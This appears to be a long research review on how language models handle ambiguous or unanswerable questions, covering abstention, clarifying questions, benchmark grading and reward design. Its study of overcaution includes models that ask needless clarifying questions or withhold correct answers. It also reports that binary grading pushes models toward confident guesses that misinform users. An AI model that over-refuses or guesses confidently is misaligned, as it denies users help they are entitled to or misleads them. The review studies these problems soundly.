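When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of unanswerable questions on which it declined or asked barely changed, falling from 46.6 to 45.4 per cent, or about seven questions out of 594. The TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. Training a model to reason is different from changing this setting and can have its own effects.

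### What the passages contain

In one test, Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with C5, general web text from which they had removed all Wikipedia content. The six models searched more, and their average TPC rose from about 730 to 2,600, but they declined or asked almost exactly as often as before (50.1 per cent, compared with 50.2). The paper's summary says noisy retrieval makes over-searching worse, which is true when measured by TPC. An outdated copy of Wikipedia from 2018 lowered the rate of declining or asking to 47.9 per cent, and the live web lowered it most. The researchers suggest that the web contains more apparent answers and more conflicting signals.

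The content of the passages mattered more than their general quality. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini mark every retrieved passage that gave a reason not to answer, such as a statement that something is unknown or that the question rests on a mistake. They called these passages negative and all the others positive, though some of the positive ones seem to have been merely irrelevant. The six models declined or asked on 16 to 20 per cent of unanswerable questions when every passage was positive and on 89 to 99 per cent when every passage was negative, with rates in between when the results were mixed. But only 13 to 22 per cent of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative.

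These comparisons are between different questions, so the passages may not explain the whole difference. A famous mystery is likely to have an article stating that nobody has solved it, and a model may already have learned that in training. The comparison also leaves out questions on which a model declined without searching. Adding negative passages to the collection is a better test of their effect, which was much smaller in that test (described below).

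Negative passages rarely exist for vague questions. People write about unknown facts about the world, such as the location of Atlantis. They also write things that contradict false premises. Any article on tigers will mention that they give birth to cubs, which contradicts the premise that they lay eggs. But if a user asks for the capital of Georgia, one article gives Tbilisi as the capital of the country, another gives Atlanta as the capital of the American state, and there is no reason for either to mention that a reader might have meant the other. The missing information is which Georgia the user meant, and no document records that.

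Tao and colleagues report a similar difference for search agents from 2026, which tended to notice factual errors in a question more easily than unclear names or missing criteria. The researchers' explanation is that an error conflicts with the evidence the agent finds, while an unclear name or missing criterion usually does not, so the agent follows one plausible path.

Some sources are partial exceptions. Wikipedia's disambiguation pages list the different things that share a name. A staff handbook might state that "leave depends on the office where you work", which would indicate what a model should ask. A table of all three cities' figures would also show that the answer varies.

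### Earlier questions in the conversation

Earlier questions in a conversation can affect how a system treats a vague one. Xie and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini in conversations of one to nine turns, keeping the last question the same and varying the ones before it. The model declined or asked less and less after a run of answerable questions, and a mix of answerable and unanswerable ones lowered the rate by a smaller amount. After a run of unanswerable questions, the rate stayed about the same or rose slightly.

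A workplace system probably gets mostly answerable questions, which is the condition with the largest drop. An employee who asks about leave after getting five correct answers about expenses may therefore be more likely to get an unqualified "28 days" than someone who asks about leave first. A test that puts every vague question in a fresh conversation would miss this effect. However, the result comes from a single older model, and earlier turns in real conversations sometimes contain the missing detail, which could offset the effect.

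### Prompts and added documents

Xie and colleagues tried four training-free remedies on six models. The first was an instruction to explain why and reply "I don't know" if the question was unanswerable. The second added five worked examples to a similar instruction. In the third, the model first classified the question as answerable or not. The fourth left the prompt unchanged and added ten invented passages per question to the document collection, each explaining why information on the topic was unavailable or uncertain.

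| Remedy | Correct answers on answerable questions | Declined or asked on unanswerable questions | Tokens per correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Instruction with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Classifying the question first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added passages | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three changes to the prompt raised the rate at which models declined or asked on unanswerable questions by 10 to 13 points, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. That brought the rate above the 52.5 per cent that the same six models had reached without search. The effect on accuracy varied by model. With the plain instruction, Qwen3-235B declined or asked 16 points more often and lost no accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B did so 17 points more often but lost 5.5 points of accuracy.

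The added passages raised the rate by only 3.6 points. The researchers think many of these passages ranked too low for the search to return them, or that ordinary passages outnumbered them. The added passages were also generic, covering topics such as gaps in data and legal restrictions. A sentence written for a particular question, such as the handbook line about offices, might work better, but this experiment did not test one.

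None of these results is broken down by category, so the improvement on vague questions is unknown. Most of the overall improvement could have come from the other two categories. One of the worked examples is "Who will be president of the United States in 2050?", which closely resembles the questions about future events. Only one example is vague, "What is the weather like?", and it is paired with the reply "I don't know". A user who asks about the weather has left out a place and perhaps a time, and could supply both in a few words if asked.

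## What training and grading reward, and what users need

The tests by Xie and colleagues gave a model credit for replying "I don't know" or asking the user a question, but most benchmarks would give it none for either. Suppose a benchmark includes the leave question and gives one point for the figure that applies to the asker and none for any other reply. A model that always replies "28 days" averages 0.475 points. A model that always asks "Which office do you work in?" scores 0, although 95 per cent of askers would get their correct figure one turn later. Listing all three cities' figures would score 0.95 if the grader accepts lists and 0 if it requires a single figure.

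Developers use scores like these to choose between models, and often as the reward in training. If guessing scores best, developers will tend to end up with models that guess.

### Why guessing beats declining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that binary grading rewards guessing. They call a grader binary if it scores every reply 1 or 0 and always gives "I don't know" a 0. Under such a grader, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Students face the same incentive in an exam without negative marking. The argument doesn't depend on how a model works, so it also applies to a retrieval system whose search fails to settle the answer.

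Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Published scores show this effect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempts almost every question and gets over three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

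Grading is only half of their explanation. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it missed. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the text, a model at this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but binary grading doesn't reward declining. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

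### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The prompt states a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

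which is above 0 only when q is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, and the 2026 version has 3.) A target of 0 gives ordinary binary grading. Exams have long used such penalties. The new elements are that the prompt states the penalty and that mainstream benchmarks would adopt it, so that a cautious model no longer drops down the main leaderboards.

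For the leave question, q is 0.475 over all askers. With a target of 0.5, the guess averages 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05 points, so declining is slightly better. With a target of 0.25, the penalty is a third of a point and the guess averages 0.30, so answering is better again.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple precaution, having each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the precaution reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer watching the accuracy score would have dropped it. When the prompt stated how answers would be scored, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than declining every question.

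One doubt about the proposal was whether a single model could learn to follow different targets. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier attempt that used these penalties as training rewards. The trained model made about as many errors whatever the target. They trace the failure to how GRPO, a common training method, scales scores. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, then reinforces the replies that score above the group's average. It also divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. If six of eight replies are right and two are wrong, the right ones get a weight of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty, which was supposed to convey the target, affects the weights only in groups that mix right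 answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on, so that they would not outweigh the rest. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then declined about 19 per cent of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49 per cent at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. So one model can respond to a stated target, though at 0.9 this one's accuracy was still nine points short.

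Declining also deprives users of correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration (a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average) from discrimination (its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones). A model that is 60 per cent confident in every answer, and right 60 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate and a typical level of discrimination. To reduce its error rate to 5 per cent, it had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. With discrimination at the top of the range usually reported for factual questions, it still had to withhold about 28 per cent. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that such errors are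 not inevitable because models can abstain. The simulation is consistent with that, but it shows that abstaining can also withhold many correct answers.

Yona and colleagues would rather have models hedge. They argue that a model should sound sure if it would give the same answer when asked again, and unsure if it might give a different one. The user then keeps the correct answers and gets a warning with the doubtful ones. Hedging would have helped with Kalai's birthday, where three attempts gave three dates. It would not help with the leave question if all ten attempts give 28, and they explicitly exclude genuinely ambiguous questions from their argument.

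Kalai and colleagues exclude them too. Their definition of an error judges a reply only by what is in the prompt, so it doesn't cover an answer about mobile phones given to a user who asked about "phones" but meant landlines. This is the main reason to doubt that penalties alone would stop models from answering vague questions confidently. The model estimates q itself. If a handbook passage plainly says 28 days, the model might well put q at 0.95 and answer at every target below that. To arrive at 0.475, it would have to account for the people in Berlin and Boston who type the same words.

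Penalties for wrong answers also leave "I can't give you a figure" and "Which office do you work in?" with the same score of 0. A model that learned perfectly from these scores would learn when not to answer, but it wouldn't learn to prefer the question, which is the reply that gets the employee a figure.

### Judging one reply at a time

Chat models also learn from people's preferences. Annotators read a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones they ranked highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this procedure teaches models not to ask. An annotator who compares "You get 28 days" with "Which office do you work in?" sees one complete answer and one reply with no answer. The question only helps two messages later, and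 the annotator never sees those messages.

One method ranks replies by how the conversation ends. For each question from AmbigQA and a related dataset, each listed answer represents a simulated user who wants that answer. If the candidate reply is a clarifying question, each simulated user responds to it and the model then gives a final answer. The candidate's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way, without the extra turn, and ranks higher in a tie.

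The table shows results on AmbigQA for three small models from 2023 and 2024. The scores are F1, which compares the answers users received with the answers they wanted.

| Base model | Answers directly | Always asks, trained with one-turn preferences | Always asks, trained on how the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

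Looking ahead one exchange improved scores by 4 to 6 points. But the models in the last two columns always asked a clarifying question, and the training only ranked these questions against one another. So the result shows only that one-turn judgments are worse at identifying useful questions. It's plausible that annotators prefer answers over clarifying questions, but this result doesn't show that.

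The gains may also be larger than real users would see. GPT-4 played the users in the evaluation, and it could see the answer each user wanted. Zhang and colleagues discarded responses that contained the answer, but subtler hints could remain. A real employee could tell the system which office they work in, but couldn't hint at the answer because they don't know it. Such hints might help explain why Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even though those questions had nothing to clarify, though the researchers count this rise as a further benefit of asking.

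They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. These models asked on 56 to 61 per cent of questions and scored 24.3 to 29.1, well below the models that always asked. Llama 2's choices matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for choosing at random while asking equally often. It did better at answering directly when the question was clear and its answer would have been right (61.9 per cent, compared with 55.4).

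The scoring gives every reading equal weight, however common it is. For the leave question, "28 days" would satisfy one simulated user in three, even if 97 per cent of the staff worked in London. The extra turn counts against a clarifying question only in a tie, so asking beats answering directly whenever it satisfies one more user. A model trained this way could learn to ask employees a question that hardly any of them need.

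### What each stage of training does

To see whether training makes models less willing to decline, researchers can test the same model before and after each stage. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *AbstentionBench* as part of a larger survey. They assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models on them, including several versions of the same model from different stages of training. They counted caveats and clarifying questions as abstention, along with "I don't know". Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

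Abstention hardly improved with model size. Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost the same average scores across the datasets. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparisons between stages of training are more likely to still hold.

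The researchers used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The series starts from Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text. In the first stage the model learns to imitate example replies, and in the second it learns from preferences between replies. Both stages generally made the model abstain more often when it should. So in this case preference training did not have the harmful effect that Zhang and colleagues suspected, at least on abstention in this broad sense.

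The exception was questions whose accompanying material lacked a necessary fact, such as a maths problem with a condition removed. On these, the trained model abstained less often than the original, and most of the drop came in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues think the example replies may have included few such problems.

In the third stage, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems, and gets a reward for correct results. It abstained less after this stage. This is consistent with the scoring argument's prediction, because declining never earns the reward if every training problem has an answer.

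The researchers then compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less on average, and they did worse even on maths and science, the subjects they had trained on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 had learned from other models' written-out reasoning rather than directly from rewards, so the 24 per cent drop is weaker support for the scoring argument than the third stage of Tülu 3.

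The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it could also read the models' reasoning, although the final replies were still definite. In one maths problem, s1.1 made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. But including the reasoning also made the judge count more abstentions on questions that did have answers, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Doubt in the reasoning is therefore only a rough sign that the model has recognised a gap. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, showed a similar difference between its reasoning and its answers in the Ambig-DS tests.

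### Rewarding shorter reasoning

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models. They compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1. The ordinary models did better at abstaining than at answering, while performance across the reasoning models was better at answering.

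They also gave people 24 of the questions, half of them unanswerable, and analysed the replies of 83 participants. On each question, people first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed their answer or what was missing. They usually recognised the unanswerable questions, and spent about as long on them as on the answerable ones. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably more, although they typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. The comparison favours people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and it uses only their first choice. The models' prompt didn't offer the two options, though it did warn that information might be missing.

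The researchers therefore designed a reward that discourages reasoning after the gap has come to light:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences. Another language model identifies the first one that mentions missing information, and k is that sentence's number. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains at sentence 40, it gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. If it abstains at sentence 12 instead, it gets about 0.92. If it guesses at sentence 40, it gets 0.125.

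They trained four small models (three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion) using this reward, called SURE, and two simpler rewards for comparison. About 60 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable.

| Reward | Reasoning on unanswerable questions, average tokens | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | −0.02 |
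| Accuracy, minus a penalty for length | 243 | −0.09 |
| SURE | 591 | −0.03 |

The share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by an average of 0.175 according to the results section, but the abstract gives the gain as 14.7 per cent. SURE shortened the reasoning by 44 per cent over both kinds of question.

Abstention improved under all three rewards, including the accuracy-only reward, which barely shortened the reasoning. The efficient reasoning credited in the title is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. All three rewards gave full accuracy marks to a justified abstention, and abstaining was right for more than half of the questions, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. SURE's advantage is that it cut reasoning on unanswerable questions by about half while losing less accuracy than the plain length penalty.

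Together with the Tülu 3 results, this suggests that training with rewards doesn't have to make models guess if the training includes questions that the model should decline and rewards it for declining them. For vague questions, the training would also have to reward asking for clarification. Tsvilodub and colleagues, like Kalai and colleagues, give a clarifying question the same credit as "I don't know".

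### What a question costs the user

How much credit a clarifying question deserves depends on what it does for the user, which a short calculation can estimate. Let a wrong answer cost the user 1 and a correct one 0. Let c be the cost of having to answer a clarifying question, on the same scale. If the most common reading covers a share p of askers, and the system is right with probability a once it knows the reading, then

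cost of answering = 1 − p × a

cost of asking = (1 − a) + c

Asking is better when c is less than a × (1 − p). In the leave example, the expected loss is 0.525 from answering and 0.05 + c from asking, so asking is better if c is below 0.475, meaning that a clarifying question is less than about half as bad for the employee as a wrong figure. If 97 per cent of askers work in London, the limit drops to 0.95 × 0.03, or about 0.03. Over a hundred such queries, asking every time would add a hundred turns and prevent about three wrong answers.

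The value of c depends on the stakes as much as on the user's patience. Suppose it takes ten seconds to answer a clarifying question. If a wrong leave figure takes an hour to sort out, c is 10/3,600, or about 0.003, and asking is worthwhile even when 97 per cent of the staff are in London. If a wrong date for the first Harry Potter film wastes half a minute, c is about 0.33, and asking is worthwhile only if the most common reading covers less than about 65 per cent of users.

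Listing every answer also carries a loss, ℓ, because the user has to find the right line. If the search has found the passages for every reading, the total loss from listing is (1 − a) + ℓ. Listing therefore beats the other two replies when ℓ is less than both c and a × (1 − p). This is easy to satisfy with three offices, but with forty, ℓ may well be larger than c.

Answering with a stated assumption falls in between. Users get their answer at once if the system assumes the right office. Otherwise, those who notice the assumption can correct it, which takes one more turn, and those who don't are misled.

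The table compares the four replies using invented but reasonable values. A clarifying question or a correction carries a penalty of 0.1, each extra line in a list carries a penalty of 0.01, and 80 per cent of the people with a different office notice the assumption.

| Offices and askers | Direct answer | Stated assumption | List | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 offices, 50% in London | 0.525 | 0.185 | 0.070 | 0.150 |
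| 3 offices, 97% in London | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.150 |
| 3 offices, 99% in London | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.150 |
| 40 offices, 50% in London | 0.525 | 0.185 | 0.440 | 0.150 |

A list is best when there are few readings and none dominates, and a question is best when there are many. When one reading dominates, the system should answer and state its assumption. The calculation ignores the few extra words this takes, so stating the assumption is never worse than guessing silently. The other results depend on the invented values. In the last row, for example, stating the assumption would beat asking a question if about nine in ten of the users whose question was misread noticed the assumption.

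There is therefore a good case for answering when most people who type the same words mean the same thing, as they often may. People leave out details they expect listeners to fill in, and listeners do fill them in. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that someone asked "Who is the prime minister?" may name the one in their own country. A system that asked "Of which country?" every time would be tiresome. An organisation has to find out from its own users how often one reading dominates, because AmbigQA lists the readings of a question without recording how many people meant each.

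However, a low average error rate can hide the fact that the same people get the wrong answer each time. If 97 per cent of the staff work in London, a system that silently assumes London gives the other 3 per cent a wrong figure whenever they ask. Some errors are also worse than others. An employee in Berlin who believes the London figure loses two days of leave, while one in Boston may book eight days that they don't have. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that too high a number on a lift's capacity sign is much worse than a small mistake in a student's revision notes. An organisation with staff like these might want its system to ask where the employee works, or list the figure for each location, even when the simple rule favours answering.

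A grader could use the same penalties to score a clarifying question. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a question that leads to the right figure 95 per cent of the time should earn 0.95 − c, where c is the penalty for asking. If c is 0.1, the question earns 0.85 and the guess earns 0.475. Binary grading would give the question 0. "I don't know" should earn less than the question because the handbook contains the figure.

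### What OpenAI's guidance says about asking

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version included a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in his review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The heading covers two of the four replies in the table, but "when appropriate" leaves the model to judge when to use each. The cost rule is one way to decide. The model would state an assumption when one reading dominates, and ask when none does and there are too many to list.

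OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection headed "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people want. Honesty, another of the five values, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

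The advice on context applies before the system uses the cost rule to choose between replies. If the system can tell from the employee's account that they work in Boston, p is close to 1, so it can answer "20 days", and a question would waste a turn. Adding the four words "for the Boston office" lets an employee who has moved since the record was last updated see that the answer may not apply to them.

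Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, describe the company's position on errors as only a vague ranking: a correct answer is best, then no answer, then a wrong one. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, and it has no separate place for a clarifying question. Published guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will ask or state an assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out before the October update, usually did neither when it answered Wen and colleagues' fully stripped questions.

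## Two ways of getting a system to ask

A cost rule or a published guideline can specify when a question is worth asking, but a developer still has to get the model to ask it. The obvious first step is to put the request in the prompt. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available models this way in February 2026. In each of the benchmark's 666 conversations, the model must reply to the user's last message using retrieved passages. The prompt included instructions to admit when the passages held no answer, and to tell the user that the model needed more information when a question was underspecified.

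The models still did consistently badly on underspecified questions, because they tended to pick one plausible reading and answer it. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models followed the other instruction much better. They often responded that the passages did not contain the answer, which no model had done well in the group's earlier benchmark. Models apparently handle missing information better when it is missing from the passages than from the question.

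SemEval-2026 Task 8 is a public competition based on this work. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry for writing replies from supplied passages. Seven models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o-mini chose the one that the passages supported best. The entry scored 0.79 on answerable questions and 0.37 on the 78 underspecified ones. Part of that gap may come from scoring replies by their similarity to a reference reply, because two good clarifying questions can be worded quite differently.

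In the selection step, GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a confident reply over another model's clarifying question, presumably because an answer that sticks to one passage is faithful to it. Worked examples in the prompt helped more than refined instructions. They raised the score of GLM-4.6, the best single model, from 0.34 to 0.38 on underspecified questions, which is still about half its score on answerable ones.

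Good search did not make up for poor handling of difficult questions either. In *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026) came second of 38 teams at retrieval but 20th of 29 at writing replies from the results. They blame this mainly on not planning for questions that the documents could not answer.

### A check trained on questions that only look vague

*A Small Model Asks Better* (October 2026) comes from the same IBM group and leaves the decision to a small model trained for that purpose. The researchers built a dataset called ClariEdge, with 3,892 conversations that each end in a question. The questions are of three kinds:

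- *Ambiguous* (1,071): the assistant has recommended two credit cards, and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card".
- *Plainly clear* (2,000): the user asks for the capital of France.
- *Deceptively clear* (821): the user asks when the services of "this division" are available, having said earlier that they work in the Northeast division.

The researchers use the term "hard negatives" for questions that look vague but are clear in context. In the leave example, a hard negative would be "How many days of leave do I get?" from an employee who mentioned the Berlin office two messages earlier.

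Most of the hard negatives came from a large model's failed attempts to write ambiguous questions. The researchers had Mistral-Large-3 read conversations and write ambiguous follow-up questions, then reviewed the results by hand. Questions that really were ambiguous joined the first group, and those that the conversation already settled became hard negatives. Annotators wrote the other ambiguous questions. They were given a type of thing, such as parks, and several named examples from the documents, and wrote a question that could refer to any of them, such as "What are the park's opening hours?" A program then added each question to the end of an existing conversation. About a quarter of the time, that conversation was on a different topic.

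The trained model is designed to run twice. Before the search, it reads only the conversation, which is enough to catch the question about the credit card. After the search, it also reads the passages. This second run is meant to catch questions that seem clear until the passages show otherwise. For example, a user might ask whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken, which sounds like a question about one language, but the passages mention Welsh, Breton and Cornish. Each run produces either "CLEAR" or a clarifying question, and if either run produces a question, the system puts it to the user. The leave question would probably pass the first run, since nothing in the conversation suggests that leave varies by office, so the second run would have to catch it.

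### Opposite errors from the same instructions

The researchers trained three models on 3,509 of the examples with LoRA, a low-compute method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They tested these models on the other 383 examples, along with seven models that had not had this training but were all given the same written instructions on when and how to ask. The table shows the share of questions each model classified correctly.

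| Model | Ambiguous (104) | Plainly clear (200) | Deceptively clear (79) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, trained | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, instructions only | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.8% | 83.0% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification too often. It identified nearly all the ambiguous questions, but also requested clarification for more than a quarter of the plainly clear questions and more than half of the deceptively clear ones. GPT-4o, an older model, asked too rarely and missed over half of the ambiguous questions.

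The two models were nevertheless about equally good at telling ambiguous questions from deceptively clear ones. All the deceptively clear questions belong to the stage before the search, so the fairest comparison is with ambiguous questions from that stage. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 94.8 per cent of those and 51.9 per cent of the deceptively clear ones, a difference of 43 percentage points. GPT-4o flagged 60.3 and 7.6 per cent, a difference of 53. The models differ mainly in how readily they ask, and a stronger or weaker instruction may change only that readiness. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, it made fewer wrong assumptions but asked many more repeated questions.

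Training made the Granite model better at telling ambiguous questions from deceptively clear ones. The trained model flagged 84.5 per cent of the ambiguous questions at this stage and 3.8 per cent of the deceptively clear ones. Without training, the same model flagged 34.5 and 44.3 per cent, so it asked more often when the conversation had already settled what the question meant than when the question was ambiguous.

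A model that over-asks can ask more needless clarifying questions than useful ones, because most user questions are clear. Suppose that, of 1,000 user questions, 100 are ambiguous, 800 are plainly clear and 100 are deceptively clear. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol would ask 93 useful clarifying questions and 272 needless ones, GPT-4o would ask 48 and 84, and the trained model would ask 91 and 8.

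The hard negatives account for much of the improvement. The researchers trained another 3-billion-parameter model, Granite-4.0-micro, with and without them. Leaving them out cut its accuracy on deceptively clear questions from 87.3 to 35.4 per cent, while accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 84.6 to 97.1 per cent. Accuracy on plainly clear questions barely changed, so the smaller training set is unlikely to be the cause. Without hard negatives, the model seems to have learned to ask whenever a question contained a phrase like "this division", even if the user had already named the division.

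### What a good clarifying question offers

The reference questions take the three forms described earlier, and include a short answer for each option only when there are two or three options. For the leave question, the reference question would be "You get 28 days in London, 30 in Berlin and 20 in Boston. Which office do you work in?" The employee then has the figure and needn't reply.

The researchers score a clarifying question by the options it offers:

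precision = correct options offered / all options offered

recall = reference options offered / all reference options

For the question about Common Brittonic, the reference lists Welsh, Breton and Cornish. A model offered Welsh, Cornish and Cumbric. Cumbric isn't in the reference, but it also descended from Common Brittonic, so all three options are correct and precision is 3/3. Breton is missing, so recall is 2/3. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.80.

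Low recall is the more serious fault for users, because someone whose option is missing may think the system can't help them. Once passages were available, GPT-5.6 Sol and the trained Granite-4.1-3B both had a precision of about 96 per cent, but recall was 63.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.7 per cent for Granite. GPT-5.6 Sol left out more than a third of the reference options, despite instructions to list them.

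These scores cover only the questions that each model flagged as ambiguous. A fairer comparison covers all 104 ambiguous questions and counts a model as offering no options when it missed the ambiguity. On that measure, the trained model offered an average of 78 per cent of the reference options, GPT-5.6 Sol 68 per cent and GPT-4o 34 per cent. But nobody replied to the models' clarifying questions, so the study doesn't show how many users would have got the right answer.

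### How far the result reaches

The trained model caught 91.3 per cent of the ambiguous test questions, but there were only 104 of them, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 95 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol caught two more. The trained model's advantage is that it seldom asks needlessly, and its lead on that measure is far too large to be due to chance.

The 100 per cent accuracy after retrieval is the least informative figure. That part of the test has 46 ambiguous questions, 150 plainly clear ones and no deceptively clear ones. The clear questions come from existing conversations, while annotators wrote the ambiguous ones for the test and a program attached them to conversations. A model might tell them apart by their style or by a sudden change of topic, without comparing the retrieved passages. The researchers also expanded the search when a question was ambiguous, to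 bring in more readings, whereas In and colleagues found that a single search, as in ordinary use, often misses some.

This part of the test leaves out a case that a workplace system would often face. An employee mentions the Berlin office and asks about leave two messages later, and the search returns the passages for all three cities. The model should answer "30 days", although the passages alone suggest that it should ask.

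The labels for deceptively clear questions are also less certain than they appear from the scores. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 test questions and disagreed on four, all of them among the 20 deceptively clear ones. They agreed on 80 per cent of those 20, whereas the trained model matched the official label for 96.2 per cent of all 79 such questions. The sample is small, but the model may have learned the reviewers' conventions as well as a general skill. For example, the dataset labels "Price?" as clear after a discussion of several products, on the assumption that the user is asking about all of them. A model gets no credit for replying "Which one?", though some users would find that reply reasonable.

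The untrained models had no examples of such conventions, while the trained ones had 742 hard negatives. A few worked examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap. Bondarenko and colleagues found that such examples narrowed it slightly, but earlier studies cited by the IBM researchers found little benefit.

Another limit is that the dataset's ambiguous questions refer to something without naming it, as in "the park" or "this credit card". The leave question has no such phrase; it omits a fact about the person asking. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often when a vague phrase had replaced a technical term than when the scope was missing. The trained check might well have the same weakness, so its accuracy on questions like the one about leave could be much lower than 91.3 per cent.

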